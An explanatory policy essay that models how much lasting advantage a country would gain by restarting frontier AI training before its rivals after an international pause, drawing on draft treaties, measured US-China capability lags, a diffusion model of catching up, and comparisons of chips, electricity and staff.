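# The strategic value of resuming frontier AI training before rival states

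## A pause that ends in some countries before others

Frontier AI training produces AI models that are at least as capable as the best existing ones. A developer runs enormous amounts of data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its performance. A pause would be an agreement among states to stop such training for a time. No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted several, and most of the drafts assume that the pause will eventually end.

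A pause on frontier AI training might not end everywhere at once. If one country could resume in January and its rival only in July, the first would gain six months of training that the second could not match. Before signing an agreement, both governments would want to know how much of an advantage those six months would give, and whether it would fade or give the first country power that its rival could never undo. Nobody has observed such a pause end, so any answer has to rely on measured gaps between today's AI programmes, formal models with assumed inputs, draft treaties and the history of arms control.

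### What a pause would stop

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses, and would ban any new run above 10^24 FLOP. Models that predate the agreement could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training, and inspectors would have to approve anything above 10^22. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years. The ban would apply well below the frontier, since between 50 and 100 existing models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP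 by mid-2025.

Much AI work would continue during the pause. Companies could still run and sell their existing models. They could keep their chips, as long as every cluster larger than sixteen H100s was in a declared facility open to inspection. Factories could keep making AI chips wherever inspectors could track the output, and the draft exempts uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. So when training resumed, each country would have whatever chips, customers and engineers it had gathered during the pause.

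Capability might also rise during a pause. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. If that continued through a five-year pause, a training run at the 10^24-operation limit would reach a level that took 243 times as many operations at the start. The true figure would probably be lower, because the trend comes from years in which anybody could run large experiments. But a single invention can beat the trend. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven by itself. This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as computing power. If a pause capped only computing power, each country could still improve its methods, and the gap between two countries could shift before either resumed frontier training.

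### Measuring a head start

The parties to a pause can all resume training on the same date (a common restart) or on different dates (a staggered restart). In a staggered restart, the early starter is the state allowed to resume first, a waiting state is one that must stay paused after that, and the head start is the number of months between their two dates. Both kinds of restart are permitted under the terms of the pause, whereas a state that resumes in secret or in open breach of those terms is defecting.

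A head start is a length of calendar time, and describing its effect requires other quantities. Suppose a single score could measure capability, which real indices do only imperfectly. When the pause begins, country A's best model scores 100 and country B's scores 90, so the capability gap is 10 points. A's models had been gaining 1.25 points a month, so A scored 90 eight months earlier, and B's lag is therefore eight months. B gains 2 points a month, faster than A, because it can copy what A has already shown to work. If A made no further progress, B would reach 100 in five months, which is its catch-up time.

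Now let A restart six months before B. On the day B restarts, A has reached 107.5.

| On the day B restarts | Common restart | A starts six months early |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 10 points | 17.5 points |
| Lag, in months of training | 8 | 14 |
| Catch-up time | 5 months | 8.75 months |
| Time until B draws level, if both keep their pace | 13.3 months | 23.3 months |

The inputs are invented, but the example shows why "six months ahead" is ambiguous. The same head start adds six months to the lag, less than four months to the catch-up time and ten months to the wait before B draws level. The lag has to exclude the pause itself, or a two-year halt would put B two years further behind without A having learned anything. The weakest assumption in the example is that both speeds stay constant. If A's new models help its researchers work faster, the gap widens beyond these numbers, and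 if B can copy A's new results quickly, it shrinks.

### Two proposals, and no queue

The MIRI draft puts the United States and China in charge. They are the first members of an executive council that makes every positive decision by consensus, and each can veto decisions of the technical body beneath the council. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The agreement has no end date. As possible conditions for lifting the limits, Scher and colleagues list a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with years of success, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single development project under global monitoring. They think meeting these conditions could take decades. Neither that list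 nor the articles on training, governance, revision and withdrawal set an order in which countries would resume training.

The voting rules still affect who could resume first. The United States and China would each need the other's consent to start early. Neither could avoid this by withdrawing, since a departing state must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains exposed to sabotage or even military strikes if it then works towards superintelligence. Other countries have much less protection. Amendments take effect once the council agrees, without a vote of the remaining parties, so the United States and China could in principle exempt themselves while everyone else remained bound by the pause. Scher and colleagues don't propose this, but the amendment procedure wouldn't prevent it.

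*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story of the future that its authors recommend, not a forecast. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In the story, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, AI advances under supervision until 2035, a pause follows, and progress towards superintelligence resumes in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the story.

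Press accounts make the plan sound like two policies because they describe different periods of it. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted the authors' phrase "verified slowdown" and described companies in several countries scaling up slowly, which fits the years before 2035. Semafor described a temporary pause of frontier research, which fits the years after. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the plan, add that it is meant to keep the whole process reversible.

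Under Plan A, as Scott Alexander describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), existing companies keep training models in data centres that both governments can audit. The models stay below a capability ceiling that the two countries raise at the same time and rate, and they are available to the whole world. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising at roughly the level of the most gifted humans, and those systems then work on alignment. Alexander, a blogger, contributed some of the plan's writing, but he isn't a listed author and speaks only for himself.

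Plan A requires countries to move together rather than one after another, but it gives less guidance on the restart in 2040. By then, in the story, aligned AI systems hold the final say over weapons such as nuclear missiles, and most of the rivalry that would make it matter which government goes first is gone. Alexander writes that the final stage of AI development begins in 2040 mainly for narrative flow and could just as well take until 2100. He is more worried about a pause that drags on, because arms-control treaties tend to collapse after a few decades or much sooner, and he wants the work finished before this one does. A collapse would also lead countries to restart at different times, as each became ready.

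### How limits might be lifted

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, noticed that people who draft AI agreements put most of their effort into the restrictions and very little into the ending. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, separates a relaxation condition, which raises the limit on training when somebody meets it, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good. He then examined eight treaty regimes:

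- the START nuclear reductions
- the Washington Naval Treaty
- the Non-Proliferation Treaty
- the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright
- the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences
- the Biological Weapons Convention
- the Paris Agreement
- the ozone agreements

None of the eight regimes includes criteria for ending its treaty entirely. Most of their exit clauses cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. START, for example, had a fifteen-year term and let a party withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The sample is small and hand-picked, and several of the regimes aim at a permanent state of affairs, such as a world without biological weapons, whereas a pause is meant to be temporary. Negotiators would therefore have little to copy, though the finding doesn't show that such criteria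 would fail.

Finke grades the possible conditions for ending a pause on accuracy (whether meeting the condition means the danger has fallen), ease of verification, how much sovereignty they leave the parties, and precedent. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and familiar from other treaties, but it scores low on accuracy, and developers could spend the final months preparing for the day it expires. A period without AI incidents is also easy to verify, but someone who wanted the pause to continue could stage an incident. If the parties waited for a joint global project, any state whose membership was compulsory could block the restart. Only progress in preparedness, by which he means safety research plus society's ability to absorb shocks, scores high on accuracy, but it has almost no precedent. The remaining options are to set no condition, to rely on withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances,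 or to let a later body write the conditions.

Finke mostly treats relaxation as a change in the limit for everybody, but countries would not naturally pass his preparedness tests on the same date. One possible test requires a capable model to produce no harmful output while well-paid testers attack it for a fixed time. A laboratory in one country might pass while its foreign competitors were still failing. If a treaty then raised the limit only for that country, its safety rules would have staggered the restart, quite possibly in favor of the country that was already ahead.

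He recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation proposes the conditions. If the parties can't agree on them by the end, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it. If unanimity looks too unlikely, he suggests naming a subset of signatories whose consent would be enough, which makes membership of that subset very valuable. He would also let signatories withdraw on four months' notice, so that they could respond to an outsider who suddenly acquired chips. Four months is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build out a frontier data centre.

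Withdrawing openly on those terms would give a state only a short head start over an alert rival. A state that gave notice on 1 March could train from 1 July, and a rival that gave notice three weeks later would be three weeks behind. A long head start would require, for example, terms that hold one side back or a rival that cannot restart quickly even when allowed to.

### Where official policy stands in November 2026

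Governments are nowhere near this stage. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China announced regular talks on AI. The White House promised a meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and he does not use it in the technical sense. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes closely matching announcements in which both governments undertake to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Beijing calls the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, and its foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" in a statement carried by Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

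In October, specialists who spoke to the American state broadcaster VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected little more than incident notification. The consultant Paul Triolo pointed out that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue now existed and that the two sides were establishing the channel. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The article does not say whether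 the November round had taken place.

None of these announcements limits training, let alone sets out a pause or a timetable for ending one. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages from the present to the safe development of superintelligence. Secure channels between officials belong to the second stage, and negotiations over a training ban come in the third.

### Who might go first

No treaty text settles the matter, so it is useful to distinguish cases by where the early starter stood before the pause. If the leading state restarts first, its head start adds to its existing lead, as in the table above. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the leading state would currently be the United States.

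If the follower restarts first, it can catch up while the leader stands still. Country B, whose catch-up time is five months, would draw level after five months and be slightly ahead after six. Any head start longer than the catch-up time reverses the ranking. A leader is unlikely to offer that much, but it might concede a month or two to get the follower to sign an agreement. Alexander expects China to find even a common ceiling attractive, because China is behind and a tie would be an improvement.

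The third case is a group of allies that restarts together, for instance the United States with its NATO partners while China waits. Finke's hypothetical agreement has exactly those signatories, and it could split this way if the allies accepted only one another's safety tests. The waiting state would then face the combined chips, staff and electricity of several countries, including some that have no frontier laboratory. It would also have more places to learn what the early starters had found.

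## How large today's lead is and how followers close it

Researchers can measure the capability gap and the lag between two countries' models, but they can only estimate the catch-up time, because no leading country has stopped training long enough for a follower to catch up.

### The measured lags

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, its analysts take the best Chinese model to date and calculate how long ago the best American model last scored no higher. They treat scores within one point as equal. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven, the figure Finke uses. The fourteen-month lag came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. When the comparison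 ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, then eight months old, and the best American score was nearly nine points above the best Chinese one.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. It put the open models three months behind in October 2025 and four months, or 8 points, behind in May 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, so this partly repeats the comparison between Chinese and American models.

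The lag may be longer on hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 study in which the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, gave a higher estimate in May, saying that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents the release as a sign of how quickly the lead can shrink. Amodei's estimate could still be right, since a model can do well on general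 benchmarks and still be behind at hacking.

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests matters a great deal. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), goes through the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published for its Kimi K3 model. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose which results to publish and had a strong incentive to choose flattering ones.

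The size of the lead in months depends on how points are converted to time. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, 8 points is almost seven months of progress, yet Epoch reports a four-month lag for open models. A likely reason is that the best score jumps with new releases. Suppose the best American model stays at 150 for half a year, and then a new one scores 158. Four months later, a Chinese model at 150 is four months behind, counting from that release, but almost seven months behind if one divides 8 points by the average pace.

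The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures lag on release day and puts GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier on a different index. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model and grows until its next release, so this method tends to give smaller numbers than a daily average.

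All these figures rely on published models, but companies train and use models before releasing them, and release some to only a few customers. Benchmarks also miss differences in practical usefulness. DeepSeek's R1 alarmed American investors in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work, and that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. If they are right, the lag in useful work was once longer than the benchmarks suggested and has since shrunk.

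Based on this evidence, a reasonable estimate of the lead in general capability is four to seven months. The size of the lead is more uncertain for hacking and for anything companies do not disclose.

### Could the lead grow to one or two years?

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes today's lead as "at least several months" and says that a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible by 2028. To get there, the United States would have to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and prevent them from copying American models. The paper presents the longer lead as part of a hopeful scenario and gives no calculation for it.

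Anthropic has an obvious interest in this claim. Chinese developers compete with it, often at far lower prices, and the paper recommends that the US government restrict their access to chips, punish their copying and promote American AI abroad. The claim is therefore worth checking, though Anthropic's interest is not a reason to dismiss it.

A follower's lag can grow by at most one month per month, and only if the follower makes no progress. If China was seven months behind in May 2026, it could not be 24 months behind before October 2027. To be that far behind at the end of 2028, Chinese developers would have to take 31 months to make the progress that American developers made in 14. A 12-month lag would require a much smaller slowdown. Whether either lag is plausible depends on how much of China's progress comes from American work.

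### How the leader's work reaches a follower

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks so easily that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. Their oldest example is the transformer, which Google researchers described in an open paper in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google.

A developer can also show its rivals that an approach works without publishing its methods. In September 2024 OpenAI released early versions of o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it had done this, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. R1 scored lower than the full version of o1 on Epoch's index (139.3 against 142.7), and DeepSeek did not come within a point of o1 until an update in May 2025, five months after the full version's release.

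Released weights spread capability faster still, because the recipient gets a working model. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on top of Meta's open Llama models, and Meta in turn reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques. Today, capability spreads through released weights mostly from China to other countries, although Anthropic reports that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models closed.

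Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax ran more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. This is consistent with distillation, but V3 could also have learned it from the many ChatGPT outputs on the internet. On 8 September 2026 US agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation, and China denied it. These statements do not show how far behind Chinese models would be without distillation, which is what matters for a head start.

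The evidence on staff moves and theft is thinner. Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, but nobody seems to have measured how much this helps followers catch up. At least one leading AI company has had data stolen in a breach, and Arbel and Tokson think the industry's defences are often too weak to stop skilled state hackers. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the model without having to rediscover anything.

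Some technologies don't spread this easily. For decades, the United States and its allies have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital, and skills that are hard to write down. Chips are the part of AI that most resembles these technologies.

### What a waiting state could still use

Almost all of these channels would stay open while a state waited, because a pause on training doesn't stop anyone from learning. The waiting state's researchers could read new papers, watch which approaches worked, hire foreign staff and plan their first training run around what they had learned. If the early starter released its new weights, the waiting state could download and run them, assuming the pause allowed the use of foreign models. A Chinese head start would therefore be worth little if Chinese companies kept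 publishing their best models. American companies with a head start would give less away, because they keep their best models closed.

Distillation is harder to classify. It is a form of training, and a waiting state could use it to gain frontier capability by copying a model better than any from before the pause. But it needs very little computing power. Suppose each of those 16 million exchanges contained a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), and a developer used them to train a model that runs 22 billion of its parameters at a time, as one of Alibaba's does. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training would take about 2 × 10^21 operations. The MIRI draft requires inspectors' approval only above 10^22, so a waiting state could copy on this scale without approval unless the draft's separate restrictions on research covered distillation.

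Theft would also remain possible, and would become more tempting because the early starter would have something the waiting state could not lawfully build.

### Gan's model of catching up

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has put own research and diffusion into a single model. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that each month the follower advances by a fixed amount *a* through its own research, plus a share δ (delta) of the gap *G* that separates it from the leader:

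follower's monthly progress = *a* + δ*G*

A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy, so the second term is large. The term shrinks as the gap narrows and reaches zero when the follower draws level with the leader.

Now suppose the leader stops. The gap then closes at *a* + δ*G* a month. Own research removes the same amount every month, while diffusion removes a fixed share of whatever is left. The gap reaches zero after

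*T** = ln(1 + *u*) / δ, where *u* = δ*G*/*a*

*T** is the catch-up time, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its lag was *G*/(*a* + δ*G*) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*, which is always greater than one and rises with *u*. So the more a follower relies on copying, the longer it takes, relative to its lag, to catch a leader that has stopped.

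In the previous section's worked example, by contrast, the catch-up time was five months, shorter than the eight-month lag, because country B gained two points a month however close it got. Under Gan's assumption, B would slow down as it ran out of things to copy.

Gan uses a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve. Both come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The one-year figure is the group's judgement, not a measurement. At constant speeds, these inputs imply that diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap each month and supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. In Gan's full version, where research speeds up as models improve and chips accumulate, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's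 initial progress.

The 81% follows from the two inputs and changes a lot when they change, so quoting it as a finding about China would be a mistake. With the same catch-up time and constant speeds, a four-month lag implies 94% and an eight-month lag 58%.

The full version also seems to make the follower too weak. The follower's own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power, and real followers probably have more than that. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing was over ten times that of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so ten to one is a rough guess for the ratio of the leader's computing power to a follower's. Gan assumes research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's would research at about 32% of the leader's speed. His sensitivity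 table gives a catch-up time of 9.1 months at 27% and 7.6 months at 42%. A comparison of a few companies is limited evidence about two countries, but eight or nine months looks at least as defensible as twelve.

### How quickly a head start fades

Gan doesn't work out a staggered restart, but his equations can describe one. If the early starter advances by ν (nu) a month while the waiting state stands still for *H* months, the gap when the waiting state restarts is larger by ν*H* than under a common restart.

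From then on both train, and the gap changes each month by ν − *a* − δ*G*. To isolate the effect of the head start, write this down for the staggered restart and again for the common one, then subtract. The two speeds cancel. What remains is the extra gap, which loses a share δ of itself each month, so after *t* months it is

ν*H* e^(−δ*t*)

With δ at 10.6% a month, half of the extra gap is gone after about 6.5 months. With the 13.3% of the constant-speed version, this takes 5.2 months. Here is what remains of a six-month head start, expressed as months of additional lag:

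| Months since the waiting state restarted | δ = 13.3% | δ = 10.6% | δ = 5.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 24 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

A twelve-month head start doubles every number in the table. At 10.6%, the additional lag from a six-month head start falls below one month after about 17 months, and the additional lag from a twelve-month head start does so after about 23 months.

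In this model, a head start extends the leading country's advantage only temporarily. The gap settles at (ν − *a*)/δ, the same size it would have reached without the head start. The follower never catches up as long as the leader advances faster than the follower does through its own research.

Like the earlier example, the calculation assumes constant speeds. If better models made research faster, the extra gap might not fade at all. The calculation also assumes that the waiting state gains nothing while it waits. If that state did no research of its own but still turned what it learned from the early starter into better models at the usual rate, a six-month head start would add only 0.8 to 1.6 months to a six-month lag. Most pauses would forbid that much copying, but the value of a head start depends heavily on whether the pause's terms cover distillation and whether inspectors can enforce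 them.

### If the follower goes first

If the leader waits while the follower trains, the catch-up time tells the leader how much it is giving away. With Gan's inputs, a twelve-month head start at the beginning of the pause would bring the follower level. (Later on, a shorter one would do, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. After a year, the catch-up time is down to 8.6 months.)

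A short head start from the leader lets the follower close a disproportionately large share of the gap, because the follower copies fastest when it is furthest behind. At constant speeds, a three-month head start removes 41% of the original gap and a six-month head start removes 69%. Closing the remaining 31% takes another six months.

The leader would regain most of its lead, though. Once both countries are training again, the gap reopens at the same rate as a leader's head start fades. Five months after resuming, the leader has recovered half of the lost ground, and after a year the gap is back to 86% of its original size. An early restart therefore gives a follower a period of near-equality and little more, unless it can use that period to gain something permanent.

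In the full version of Gan's model, even a follower that trained alone for 36 months, long enough to pass the paused leader, would not be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. The leader would still get there first, less than four months after restarting. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the follower is poor at its own research. The model also lets knowledge flow only from leader to follower, whereas Meta's interest in DeepSeek suggests that a leader who fell behind would copy too.

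### Cutting chips or cutting copying

To extend its lead, a leader can slow the follower's own research, mainly by denying it chips, or reduce diffusion by guarding its own models and methods. The choice makes little difference to catch-up time. With a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, a 10% cut to either adds about 0.6 months. At constant speeds, halving either one raises the catch-up time to a little over sixteen months. In Gan's full version, cutting the follower's own speed by a quarter gives 13.5 months and halving diffusion gives 14.9, but the second cut is larger, so these results don't show that guarding secrets works better.

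The extra gap from a head start fades at a rate that depends only on the diffusion rate, δ. Halving δ doubles the time the advantage lasts, as the last column of the table shows, but the duration doesn't change if the follower does half as much research of its own.

The long-run lag also depends more on diffusion than on the follower's own research. At constant speeds, halving the follower's research raises a six-month lag to 6.8 months. Removing that research completely raises it to only 7.5 months, because the follower can still copy. Halving diffusion raises it to twelve months.

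This gives another way to judge Anthropic's claim. In the model, chip controls that left copying untouched would never produce a twelve-month lead. Halving diffusion would, but slowly, since the lag would take about ten months to grow from six months to nine. In practice the two policies overlap, as Anthropic notes, because a developer needs a certain amount of computing power to distil effectively. Anthropic's lower figure is therefore possible if both policies work well, but in the model a 24-month lead by 2028 would require diffusion to stop almost entirely and very soon.

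Theft could close the whole gap in a day, so smooth leakage does not describe it either. The AI Futures Project believes that American companies are still far from being able to keep out a determined state. An early starter could train for six months and then lose the model to a rival that had waited. The group therefore suggests that the United States might end up with a larger lead by slowing down and rapidly improving security than by racing ahead.

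## What an early restart adds in computing power, staff, data and revenue

A thief who copies an AI model does not get the chips, engineers, user records or income of the company that trained it. These inputs matter because a head start fades in Gan's model only if both countries return to their old speeds. If six months of exclusive training left the early starter with more chips or better researchers, it would progress faster from then on, and part of the extra gap would last.

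### American chips and Chinese electricity

The United States would enter a pause with far more computing power than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share of new capacity rose from 60–63% in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data.

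The American lead is smaller in spending and data centres, and China leads in electricity. The figures below also draw on JPMorganChase's report *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the SAN news article *The US is winning the AI race*, and a Goldman Sachs projection cited in Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026).

| | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power supplied since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
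| AI capital spending, 2025 | $490bn | $98bn | JPMorganChase |
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies, 2026 (projected) | $764bn | $102bn | Heffernan |
| Data-centre capacity of all kinds | 53.7 GW | 31.9 GW | JPMorganChase |
| Electricity generated, 2025 | 4,670 TWh | 10,707 TWh | JPMorganChase |
| Generating capacity added, 2025 | 54 GW | 540 GW | SAN |

China's advantage in electricity will probably grow. It plans to add 1,500 gigawatts by 2030, more than the European Union's entire installed capacity, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. In advanced economies, a new transmission line can take four to eight years. Americans also increasingly object to data centres near their homes. According to an opinion article in The Brussels Times, local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first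 quarter of 2026.

But AI needs chips as well as electricity, and TIME identifies chips as the bottleneck in China. JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80% of Chinese data centres may be idle, partly because advanced servers are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The immediate constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI processors with data at high speed. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

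Chips reach rivals more slowly than ideas do, because someone has to carry them across a border or rent them out from abroad. Even so, Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Export policy could change the balance far more than smuggling. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, cites projections for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if the US government allowed large exports. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million Nvidia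 H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029.

President Trump has since agreed to H200 sales, but Beijing now steers buyers towards Chinese chips. The Associated Press's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) quotes the brokerage Bernstein's forecast that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market would fall from about 40% to 8% in a year. Epoch AI, however, finds the software for Chinese chips buggy and badly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

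### Would a waiting state keep building?

Under the MIRI draft, a waiting state could keep building data centres, and how much it lost by waiting would depend heavily on whether it did.

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A country whose total computing power grew at that rate would have 58% more after six months. If one country resumed training six months before another and both kept building at this pace, the ratio between their computing power would not change. The country that waited would lose six months of training, because unused chip time can't be saved. But its computing power would have grown in the meantime, so after restarting it would need only a little over four months to do as much computation as it had missed.

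Suppose instead that China were the one waiting and stopped building altogether for those six months. The American advantage would grow from about seven to one to about eleven to one, and would then stay there, because stocks that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same ratio. To close the gap again, China would have to build faster than the United States, using chips it could neither make nor import in sufficient numbers.

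There are two ways to express that loss in months. Heffernan summarises an Institute for Progress analysis in which 16 times the training compute gives a lead of about 13 months, before rivals recover roughly half of it through distillation. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years. If each equal multiplication of computing power adds the same amount of time, a six-month halt in construction loses about two months on the Institute's figures and two and a half to five on Alexander's. Both conversions are rough, but they suggest that a country that stopped building while it waited could lose nearly twice as much time as one that only waited.

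Companies would still have commercial reasons to build data centres during a pause. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers, and a paused company could use its research chips for that too. China's government is also willing to pay for capacity before there is demand for it. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is due to roughly double its power by early 2028, and a training ban alone wouldn't give Beijing much reason to cancel the expansion.

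Waiting to resume training would hurt data center construction more in the United States, because private investors pay for most of it and expect each generation of models to earn more than the last. JPMorganChase points out that the big cloud companies can still reverse their spending plans. So the United States, which starts with much more computing power, may also have more to lose by waiting. Long contracts would limit the damage from a six-month wait, but probably not from one lasting several years.

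### Whether researchers would leave

China and the United States both have large numbers of leading researchers. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces *The Economist*'s count of first authors at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, by the country where they work, and these two countries dominate it. TIME says the United States has the larger share of top talent. Anthropic calls Chinese laboratories' staff world-class and blames their lag on a lack of chips.

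Stanford University's AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell 89% between 2017 and 2025. News outlets agree that much of the fall came in the last year but disagree about how much. SAN reports an 80% fall in 2025 alone, which would mean that about half of the total decline came in that year. *Čína dotáhla USA ve vývoji AI, hlásí Stanfordova univerzita*, from the Czech public news channel ČT24, attributes 80% of the whole decline to the last year. China is trying to bring Chinese-born researchers home from the United States. Switzerland has the most AI researchers per head.

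No country has banned frontier training, so nobody knows how many researchers would leave one that did. Employers elsewhere would certainly try to hire them, given that Mark Zuckerberg, according to Alexander, has offered individual researchers as much as $1 billion. Staff of an international company might not have to change employer if it had an office in an allied country that had already restarted. But six months is a short time to find a job, get a visa and move a family, and most people who knew when their own country would restart would probably wait. A long or open-ended wait would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

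Governments can also stop people from leaving. When the founders of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore and sold their company to Meta, Beijing banned them from leaving China and ordered the companies to undo the sale. If Beijing agreed to wait, it could use exit bans much more widely. The United States can keep people out more easily than it can stop them from leaving. In September 2025 President Trump put a $100,000 charge on new petitions for the H-1B visa, which many foreign engineers use. If Washington kept such barriers during an American head start, it would turn away some of the people the head start might attract.

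An early starter would also train new staff, which may matter more than migration. Anthropic added more than 3,000 people in the year to the end of September 2026, growing by about 170% to about 5,300 employees. Companies can evidently make newcomers useful quickly. That helps an early starter expand, but a waiting state could also rebuild its teams within a year or so of restarting. The exception would be the few people who know how to run the largest training runs, because that skill is hard to practise anywhere else.

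### What users and agents teach a model

A paused company could still collect a lot of data. As long as it sold its existing models, it would keep recording what people asked, which answers they accepted and how they rated them. It would miss only the requests people make of a better model.

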